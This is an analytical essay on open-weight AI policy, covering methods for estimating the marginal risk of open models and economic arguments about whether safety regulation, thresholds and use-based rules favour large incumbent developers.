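Many disputes about open models arise because people don't state what they are comparing the models with. An open model that explains how to write a fraudulent email looks dangerous compared with no AI, but much less dangerous compared with the tools criminals already have. Kapoor and colleagues designed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of existing tools. They used it to assess earlier research, including Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to the victim.

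1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Hazell did this well. Unskilled criminals would plan the scam and have a model write the emails.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Criminals were already sending such emails, and Hazell gave examples, but not an estimate of the total harm.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out scams, and Hazell said little about how well they do it.
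4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite these defences. A filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, so cheaper writing need not mean more victims. Hazell did not examine whether open models would help criminals get past the filters.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Hazell discussed using AI for defence, but not how robust the existing protections were.
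6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. One assumption here is that the filters will fail. Another is that writing emails was a significant cost for criminals before AI. Hazell did not analyse either.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six, by Seger and colleagues, did not compare the help open models give with cyberattacks to the help available from closed models or the internet. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, but it cannot show that open models increase it.

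The method does not always favour release. In preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable one from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let people without technical skill make such images of a specific person, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop. The finding on software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. After the Firefox experiment, that 2024 finding needs to be rechecked before anyone relies on it.

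The result also depends on what other developers have already released. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), objects that a closed laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that the people it fears were never its customers. That is largely true while good open models are available. Without them, more of those people would have to become customers, and the laboratory could watch for them and close their accounts.

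OpenAI assessed marginal risk before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model's biological and hacking capabilities with those of closed models and three Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have little chance to intervene once the model was out. With this approach, each release makes the next one easier to justify, even if the developer of the first did no testing.

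The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model raises the existing risk by 5%. Every developer could call its own contribution minor, yet after twenty releases the risk would be more than two and a half times its starting level. Comparing each model with those from a fixed earlier date, as well as with its immediate rivals, would reveal the increase.

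The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because others may fine-tune the model later. It proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open models add beyond closed ones.

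## The case that safety regulation favours large companies

The argument that safety regulation favours large companies begins with fixed costs, which are expenses that do not depend on a developer's size. Developers have to pay to comply with safety rules, and much of that expense is fixed. Testing a model for dangerous skills, for example, takes about as much work whether ten thousand people will use it or a hundred million.

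### How a fixed cost keeps newcomers out

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $3 million a year in testing, documents and legal advice. A company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $30 million would spend 10%, which could easily be its whole profit. A non-profit that gives its model away has no sales, so the $3 million would have to come out of its grants, and probably out of its research budget.

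An open developer that sells access to its model also has trouble recovering the cost of safety tests, because any hosting company can download the same weights and sell the same service without having paid for the tests. A closed developer can recover that cost from all its customers, because nobody else can sell its model without permission.

The cost also affects companies that do not exist yet. A newcomer stays out of the market when

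expected yearly profit before compliance < yearly fixed cost of compliance.

Before the cost of complying with the law, a start-up might have a one-in-five chance of building a product that earns $10 million a year, and otherwise break even. Its expected profit would then be $2 million a year, so its founders would go ahead without the law, but with the law they would not. Nobody would see the company fail, because it would never be founded, and the incumbents would keep the customers it would have taken.

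A $3 million compliance cost would deter only start-ups that otherwise expected a profit between zero and $3 million. Those expecting more would still enter the market, and those expecting a loss would have stayed out anyway. Training a frontier model costs far more than $3 million, so the compliance cost would deter hardly anyone from building one. The same cost would matter a great deal to small developers, if the law covered them.

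Waiting for approval can cost a company more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $2 million a month on staff and computing loses $12 million during a six-month wait, while an incumbent can keep selling its existing model.

Politicians and commentators usually make this argument without figures. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, meant "endless legal compliance costs" for smaller firms, and that some had blocked European users, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), writing that Anthropic can staff a complex compliance framework and "a ten-person start-up cannot". He compared the proposals to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval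 process for their generic competitors. But he did not estimate the cost of compliance, and the testing he described was for frontier models, which ten-person start-ups rarely train.

### Stigler: why an industry might want rules

Fixed costs can make regulation favour large companies unintentionally, but the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that such favouritism is usually intended. He thought an industry normally acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". He considered rules that really hurt the regulated industry to be exceptions.

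Stigler argued that a powerful industry may prefer government restrictions to cash because cash attracts competitors. His example was the US limit on oil imports, which raised the country's fuel costs by at least $5 billion a year. New refineries would have entered the industry to claim a share of a cash subsidy, whereas import quotas kept the gains among existing refineries. He proposed that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry". He also expected such industries to try to hold back substitutes for their products and encourage goods that people buy alongside them, as butter producers would with margarine and bread.

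Stigler's main test concerned weight limits on lorries, which were taking business from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler then compared weight limits across the 48 states. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where railway journeys were long (lorries competed mostly over short distances), and where the roads were good. The railways' interests mattered, but so did the farmers' political strength and the public's interest in undamaged roads.

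For AI, the theory predicts that leading closed developers will favour licensing requirements or limits on releasing weights over subsidies that newcomers could also claim. Open-weight models compete with their products, as lorries competed with trains. The theory also predicts that companies that profit when more people run models will oppose these restrictions. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, published the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

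Stigler expected small companies to get some protection, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8%. An AI law that exempts small developers would be consistent with his view. He also thought that governments could hardly control entry to some trades, such as domestic service. Fine-tuning a model at home seems similarly hard to control, but training a frontier model seems easier to control because it takes a large data centre.

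Stigler's article has a stronger reputation than its evidence supports. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture", which people now associate with the article, never appears in it. A ProMarket essay that praises the article also lists five weaknesses, the first being that its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, is an overclaim. A pattern in lorry limits and oil quotas is a reason to look for the same thing in AI, but it does not show that any particular AI rule came about that way.

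### Salop and Scheffman: making competitors pay more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. If it instead cuts its prices below cost, it loses money until its competitors give up. Raising their costs benefits it immediately, even if they stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which raises costs more for small companies that rely on workers than for a large company that relies more on machines.

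Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. When the small companies' costs go up, they supply less at any given price. Some of their customers turn to the dominant company, which can now charge more. Holding its output constant, it gains if

rise in its own average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost × 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)).

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and m is the dominant company's market share. The letters d and s are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy d% less and the small companies supply s% more.

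If the dominant company has 60% of the market, and d is 1 and s is 2, then the fraction is 4/9. A rule that adds $9 to the small companies' cost per unit then means the dominant company can raise its price by $4, and it gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than $4. If customers would stop buying at the slightest price increase, the fraction falls to zero and the scheme fails.

Government rules are one way for a company to exclude competitors. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a compulsory product standard can do this while being "virtually costless to the predator". A closed AI developer that already has filters, logs and a testing team would pay little extra under a law that required them. So the theory predicts that established developers will support rules written around their existing practice. The theory is hard to test, because a company that sincerely believed in its safety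 practices would also want the law to require them.

The formula suits a duty that costs something every time someone uses a model, such as a requirement for hosting companies to filter and log requests. It suits testing before release less well, because a developer pays for that once per model, however much the model is used. A fixed cost like this affects competition by driving small companies out or stopping new ones from entering. Salop and Scheffman mention this possibility briefly in their 1983 paper. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, those that grow with output. Anyone who cites the 1983 paper against AI testing requirements is therefore relying mostly on its remarks about entry and exit, and has to show that the cost is large enough to change a company's decision to enter or leave the market.

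### Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to know how costly rules win political support. In 1976 he had taken a government job reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, the affected industries did not always oppose the expensive rules, and some occasionally worried that he would get rid of them.

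Yandle's explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Yandle added that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. Once the Baptists and bootleggers have the law they want, repealing it is difficult.

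The theory predicts that an AI safety rule is most likely to pass when committed safety advocates and companies that would profit from it ask for the same thing. It also predicts that the rule will probably be the same for open and closed developers, even where they differ in what they can do.

In an analysis of AI regulation, the R Street Institute compares safety advocates to Baptists, who supported alcohol bans on moral grounds, and incumbent developers to bootleggers, who profited from them. It argues that this coalition can produce rules that favour incumbents even though many advocates are "undoubtedly sincere". Legislators depend on the industry to explain the technology, which lets companies influence technical definitions, including which developers a law covers. Large companies already have lobbyists, which future founders lack. Fierce competition also gives incumbents a strong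 reason to seek protection, with quality-adjusted prices for generative AI down about 80% since 2023.

R Street would rather leave safety oversight to standards bodies, insurers and other private arrangements. Insurers have a financial reason to check on developers, but only for harms that the developer would have to pay for. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a non-profit with few assets could not pay for even much smaller harms.

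Metcalf's 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture, because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. It also sets out the harms and injustices that could follow, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. This vulnerability is a reason to build protections into a safety law, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. Nor does it suggest, by itself, that having no law would be better.

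In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude". It fits the opponents of AI regulation just as easily as the supporters. Academics who sincerely believe in open science are on the same side as Nvidia, Meta and many technology investors. But the fact that some people profit from a position doesn't prove their allies wrong, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol.

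### Duties an open developer cannot perform

The three theories apply to closed start-ups as well as open developers. But open developers cannot fulfil some duties that closed developers can fulfil by spending money.

A law might require developers to monitor how people use a model, recall it if it proves dangerous, and shut it down in an emergency. Moonshot could do this for its own service, but not for downloaded copies. A law requiring developers to recall every copy would therefore effectively ban publishing weights, which would favour closed developers, large or small.

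A legislator can avoid accidentally banning release by limiting the duty to copies that the developer controls or by placing it on whoever hosts the model. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) prefers the second approach. A company that provides access to a model can see new accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests, so it can often prevent abuse more cheaply than anyone else. But this approach does not cover people who run a model at home, where nobody monitors its use. If a government is mainly worried about them, it has to accept the risk or restrict release, because no one else can take on the duty.

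Liability raises a similar difficulty. Suppose someone downloads an open model, removes its refusals and uses it to extort money from a hospital. The criminal disappears, so the hospital sues the original developer. A closed developer would have had a chance to stop the misuse, and could have charged customers enough to cover occasional lawsuits. The open developer had no such chance, earned nothing from the download, and would face such claims for as long as the weights stayed in use. A university's lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise against publishing a model at all.

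But if a developer can never be liable for modified versions of its model, it has no financial reason to consider the hospital when deciding whether to publish. A law could make the developer liable only for misuse it could have foreseen and tested for. Since removing refusals is common and cheap, a court might consider much misuse foreseeable, so even this compromise could leave a small developer with a large and unpredictable risk.

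### How uncertainty deters customers

The prospect of a rule can drive away a developer's customers before the rule is passed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how this might work in a post on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He praised the model and said he "might be fine" with open weights at that level of risk, but he expected the Trump administration to treat Chinese models as a threat. It would not need to ban them, because officials could warn that the models might contain backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to gain control. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote, as quoted in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026).

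A bank considering Kimi K3 has to ask whether its regulator will object next year, which its lawyers cannot predict, and what it would cost to rebuild its software around another model. The bank may well choose an American closed model, even if Kimi is cheaper and no ban ever comes. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, cannot remove the doubt by complying, because the rules do not exist yet.

The bank would have had some reason to worry that month. The administration had earlier explored putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may need a licence to supply. It had also considered holding US companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. Stout points out that an Entity List entry would not stop an American from downloading published weights, but a cautious compliance department might not rely on that. Officials were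 also accusing Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Supporters of open weights told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open models, including those whose developers had not copied anything.

TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models was in force on 28 July, but it advised companies to record the source, version, licence, hosting location and owner of every model they used. Much of this is ordinary security practice, but it would also be useful to a company if a ban came.

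David Sacks wrote in reply to Ball that weekend that the leading closed laboratories already had a duopoly in revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes another statement he made that week: "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet."

Sacks's accusation against the laboratories went further than what Ball had written. In the passages Dellinger quotes, Ball explains what the administration might do but does not ask for it. Ball did have a commercial reason to dislike open weights, and he said the industry had one too. He argued that open weights discourage investment in better models and lead to "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public service. Dellinger took this as a sign that Ball was defending OpenAI's profits. He was just as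 critical of Sacks, who reportedly had nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and thought Sacks's real aim was to get rid of regulation.

Stout replied to Ball that free models could move profits elsewhere in the industry without ending investment. Linux, a free operating system, does many of the same things as Windows, and companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Anyone who thinks China is giving models away to destroy American competitors can bring a trade complaint, but would have to produce evidence of underpricing and injury, and explain how a laboratory that gives its weights away could later charge enough to recover its losses. Stout argued that creating vague regulatory risk protects American companies without any of that proof, and that an outright ban would give a few of them "a legally protected moat".

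But uncertainty can also hurt closed developers. In June, a White House order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that access to an American service could end without notice. Fortune (2026) reported Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's warning that customers around the world "will plan around that uncertainty", some of them by switching to Chinese or other foreign systems. Axios listed regulatory uncertainty as one reason businesses are increasingly interested in open-weight models. The July episode is good evidence that officials can discourage customers without passing a rule. It does not show that open developers as a group lost out, since a warning about Chinese backdoors would not have given customers a reason to avoid an American open model.

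### Effect and motive

Vance made the most direct accusation of regulatory capture. He said in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the regulation is for their benefit or "for the benefit of the incumbent", according to Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*. Adam Thierer has observed that incumbent AI companies often write the rules because legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, which reports his view, calls the result "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats".

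Vance's question leaves out the possibility that a rule benefits both the public and large companies. The economist Sam Peltzman, who followed Stigler but softened his conclusions, gives the example of drug approval. Requiring companies to prove that a drug is safe and effective may improve health on balance, but large companies can bear the expense much more easily than small ones, as the Conversable Economist (2022) explains. A small company would face the same costs even if the legislators meant well.

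So the effect has to be judged separately from the intent. Salop and Scheffman give three conditions for conduct that excludes competitors: the dominant company profits, its competitors suffer, and consumers end up worse off. An economist can look for all three in prices, profits and market shares without knowing what anyone intended. For a safety rule, judging the third condition also means counting the harm the rule prevents. If a rule raised the price of AI by 5% and prevented one engineered epidemic, consumers would be far better off, even if an incumbent gained and some open developers closed.

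Thierer's other objection to safety rules does not depend on capture. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that policy "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" makes innovation less likely. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes him and combines this objection with the capture argument. A technology-specific law concentrates its benefits on a few companies and spreads its costs over everyone else, so the companies have more reason to lobby. Dickinson would mostly rely on general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud, which courts can apply to AI without new legislation. That is a reasonable way to deal with a fraudulent chatbot, but a poor way to deal with weights that could help someone start a pandemic, because courts usually act after the damage is done.

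A company may also support a rule in the hope of hurting its competitors and not succeed, because legislators exempt them or because the rule burdens the company more than it expected. An incumbent trying to protect its profits may not want strict rules at all. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international summits, but the total does not distinguish companies that wanted more regulation from those that wanted less. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, whose main fear was that the industry's influence would leave the United States with weak rules or none.

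## The case that rules can bind only the largest developers

The fixed-cost argument depends on a safety law applying to every developer, but legislators can limit one to developers above a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or its research budget. Smaller developers would then pay nothing, and the larger ones could afford $3 million many times over, so any effect on competition would favor the smaller developers.

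Dario Amodei has long argued for rules that bind only the largest developers. Lawfare observed in January 2026 that he repeatedly stressed sparing small companies that are not at the frontier. He made the argument at greater length in August, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government, who could use very powerful AI. In a reply on X, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely, and wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what it consists of. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

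Amodei then gave two California bills as examples. Anthropic supported SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. It was ambivalent about SB 1047 and objected to that bill's lower threshold. Anthropic also wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than others, and to slow the best models without slowing those catching up. He wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers ...".

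That last claim is less certain than it looks. If one leading laboratory slows down alone, it loses customers to the others. If they all slow down together, none loses customers to another leader, and each saves money on training. They would lose only if challengers used the time to catch up, which challengers could do because the rule exempts them.

### Who the proposals would cover

Anthropic's proposals changed during 2026, and they did not all set the same threshold for regulation. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they fail its safety standards. It called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and a government power to block their release.

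The detailed version, published by Anthropic (2026) as its *Advanced AI Framework*, adds a test of the developer's size. It covers a developer only if both of these are true:

- It develops models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A university would therefore be exempt even if it trained a model that large. A covered developer would have to test whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, escape human control, or automate research that could make those dangers worse. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with its worldwide revenue.

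These duties do not treat open weights separately, and some suit closed developers better. A covered developer must protect its weights from theft, which makes little sense for weights it is about to give away. In extreme cases the government could order it to restrict access to a model already in use, but a developer cannot restrict access to copies people have downloaded.

The framework includes safeguards that would make it harder for an official to favour a particular company. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Under one option the framework offers legislators, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. These safeguards would not help if the standards themselves suited closed models.

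In July Anthropic shifted the criterion to capability, calling for tests of every sufficiently capable model and welcoming industry proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Amodei added that testing would work only if it were global and included China.

The June framework exempts small companies, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt even if its model were very dangerous. The July statement would not exempt that start-up, because it exempts weak models rather than small companies.

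Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) quotes the details. "All frontier AI companies" would have to admit the evaluators, and the government could block a company from training or releasing a model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

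Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a delay of that length could help challengers considerably. But the wait is hard to reconcile with open release at the frontier, because anyone, including competitors, can use published weights for research the same day.

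Amodei had considered controlling the pace of AI development by either capping the computing that companies use for research or blocking models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. He now prefers the second, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Blocking such models gives a laboratory a reason to improve its safeguards, but a regulator must then judge whether they are good enough. For an open developer, that judgement may depend mostly on whether anyone can make safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

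Two other parts of Amodei's plan could affect small developers even if the federal rules exempted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A state could set a lower threshold, and liability would apply without one. A small open developer that never has to file a risk report could still be sued over someone else's modified copy of its model.

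### An industry testing body

In his August post, Amodei also supported what he called Demis Hassabis's ideas for a "FINRA-like entity". Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that American brokerage firms pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

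A similar body for AI could hire people who understand the technology and revise its tests faster than Congress could amend a law. It could also base its fees on revenue, so that Google and Anthropic paid for most of the testing and a non-profit paid almost nothing.

Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA. Stigler would have been suspicious of a similar body that AI developers had to join before they could release a model, because its members could control who entered the market. They would not need to exclude anyone openly, since a test that required developers to show how they would cut off abusive users would be enough to stop open release. Whether the body helped small developers would depend on who wrote the tests, who paid and whether developers of weaker models had to join.

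### Whether AI would concentrate anyway

Amodei also replied that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, chiefly the "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing to train them. If this pattern continues, the companies that can afford the most chips will usually have the best models. He thinks open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever has the most computing, mostly the same companies and perhaps the hardware makers.

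If he is right, leaving AI unregulated would not protect small developers, because chips cost them far more than compliance would.

Recent history gives this argument some support. Anthropic's annual revenue pace reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). It grew that fast while the federal government imposed few safety rules on it. David Sacks, who opposes Anthropic's proposals, complained in July that the leading closed laboratories had a duopoly in revenue. If they did, federal licensing had not caused it.

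Regulation could still make an already concentrated market more concentrated. The cost of computing also does more to explain which companies lead than which can follow closely. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both come within months of matching much richer companies. Because such followers have found a cheaper way to build good models, compliance is a larger part of their total cost, and a long wait for approval could matter more to them than the price of chips.

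Kahn answers the entrenchment argument by pointing to restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that rules and competition can coexist. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a restaurant competes mainly with others nearby and costs far less to open than a frontier model costs to train.

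### What happens at the line

Suppose the law in the earlier example, which costs each developer $3 million a year, applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The start-up that the law had deterred would pay nothing, so its founders would go ahead. If their revenue ever reached $500 million, compliance would cost them 0.6% of it, and that prospect is unlikely to discourage them at the start.

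| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $0 | 0% |
| $499 million | $0 | 0% |
| $501 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| $65 billion | $3 million | 0.005% |

The disadvantage has moved from start-ups to medium-sized companies. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold pays about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as a company with Anthropic's revenue does. The full cost also applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. If a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it makes $50 million just below the threshold and $47 million just above it. Its profit doesn't return to $50 million until its revenue reaches $530 million, so a company near the threshold has a reason to postpone a product or move some revenue to another company.

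Compliance is a nuisance at $3 million. If the evaluators, reports and security programme cost $30 million instead, the company just over the threshold would lose 60% of its profit, and some companies would probably stay below the threshold on purpose. The case for a threshold therefore depends on how much compliance costs.

A legislator can ease the jump in compliance costs at the threshold by giving companies two years to comply after they cross it, or by paying for their tests and phasing out the subsidy between $500 million and $1 billion. Using more than one measure of size also prevents some evasion. A revenue test alone might miss a company that gives its models away and earns its money from advertising, but Anthropic's $1 billion test based on research spending would still cover it.

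### Why the line has to move

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, has objected that a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper. As a rough illustration, suppose a rented chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years. A threshold meant for the largest developers would by then cover many start-ups and some universities.

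The objection is strong against a law that counts only operations. It is weaker against Anthropic's June framework, which would still exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget. But the framework adjusts its $500 million threshold only for inflation, not for growth in the AI market, so companies could cross it while remaining small compared with the leaders.

Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. The agency could then raise the thresholds as chips get cheaper, but the industry could also lobby over them every year. A company well above the compute threshold might argue for lowering it to cover a competitor. It could cite a real safety concern, because developers need less computing to build a dangerous model as training methods become more efficient. Anthropic says these efficiency gains may eventually call for a threshold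 based on capability.

One answer is to define the covered models relative to the best ones, for instance by testing any model within three months of the leader. The threshold would then rise as the best models improved, and developers further behind would always be exempt. But a model a year behind the frontier in 2027 may be more capable than any model was in 2026, and a virus it helped someone make would be just as deadly even if better models existed. A threshold fixed at a dangerous level of capability avoids this problem, but it would cover more developers every year, as in Ng's objection.

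No threshold can permanently exempt small developers and also cover every dangerous model. Legislators can put off choosing between these goals while only rich companies can build dangerous models, but the evidence on cyberattacks suggests that this period may be short.

### A small laboratory at the frontier

The conflict becomes unavoidable when a small open laboratory builds one of the best models in the world. Suppose it has 60 employees, $40 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million. The June framework would let it publish the weights without testing them, while the July statement would require it to test them first, even though it has far less money than Google to pay for the tests.

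The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure". It notes that a rich laboratory can absorb mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team, and says that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. But legislators still have to decide whether to exempt a smaller developer whose model exceeds the threshold, since doing so would leave out the kind of release that worries the critics.

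It seems better to test the model and have someone else pay. The June framework proposes funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund, and says a government agency could eventually do the evaluations. If this covered the whole cost, the small laboratory would pay little for testing but could still lose time. Sacks warned that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". In the earlier example, a six-month wait cost a start-up four times as much as a year's compliance. Letting developers release a model once the testers' deadline had passed would limit that cost but might let an untested model through.

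Failing the test would also affect open and closed developers differently. A closed laboratory could add a filter, limit the dangerous features to verified customers and apply again. An open laboratory would have to either change the weights and hope that nobody could easily undo the change, or keep them private. The same test would therefore leave the open developer with fewer ways to pass. That may be justified if its model is more dangerous, but it means that a size exemption removes only part of the burden.

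### Regulating uses instead of models

Some critics of thresholds would regulate the uses of AI models instead of the models themselves. A hospital that used a chatbot to screen patients would have to meet a medical standard, whether the model was open or closed, while a company that used the same model to correct grammar would not. EleutherAI would have no duties merely for publishing weights. The rules would also fit the risks more closely, since a wrong diagnosis matters more than a grammatical error.

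Use-based rules work best for users who want to obey the law. Someone using a model to make a weapon is already breaking it and will not apply for a permit. These rules therefore do little about the misuse that most concerns critics of open release.

They may not even favour small companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to ask what happens when a regulator makes demands only on the companies that adapt a model. Their game has three kinds of player: the regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and one or more specialists that adapt it for uses such as medicine. They move in this order:

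1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance, or drops out.
4. The specialist decides how much to add, or drops out.
5. The finished product earns revenue, which they share as agreed. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

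The simplest version ignores performance. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each player's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. To see how the result comes about, suppose that the two share revenue equally and that each unit of safety brings in 4 units of money. If b is the safety of the developer's model and f is the safety of the finished product, then

developer's profit = 2f − b²

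specialist's profit = 2f − (f − b)².

Without regulation, each player adds one unit of safety, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 2. If the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 1.6, the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave it all to the specialist, who must reach that level regardless.

| Rule | Developer's model (b) | Finished product (f) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
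|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. The rule made the product less safe, increased the developer's profit and removed most of the specialist's profit. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule lowered safety for two of them and lowered total safety across all three. The effect appears in a wide range of settings, provided that without the rule the developer would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

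The third row illustrates their other result, that suitable requirements for both players can make the product safer and both players richer. Without a rule, each pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. Each would gladly do more if the other had to as well, and the regulation commits them both to doing so.

The second row matters more for the dispute over entrenchment. People often propose regulating how AI is used in order to spare its developers. In the model, this can spare them at the expense of smaller companies that build on their systems. A large closed developer might reasonably prefer that to being regulated itself.

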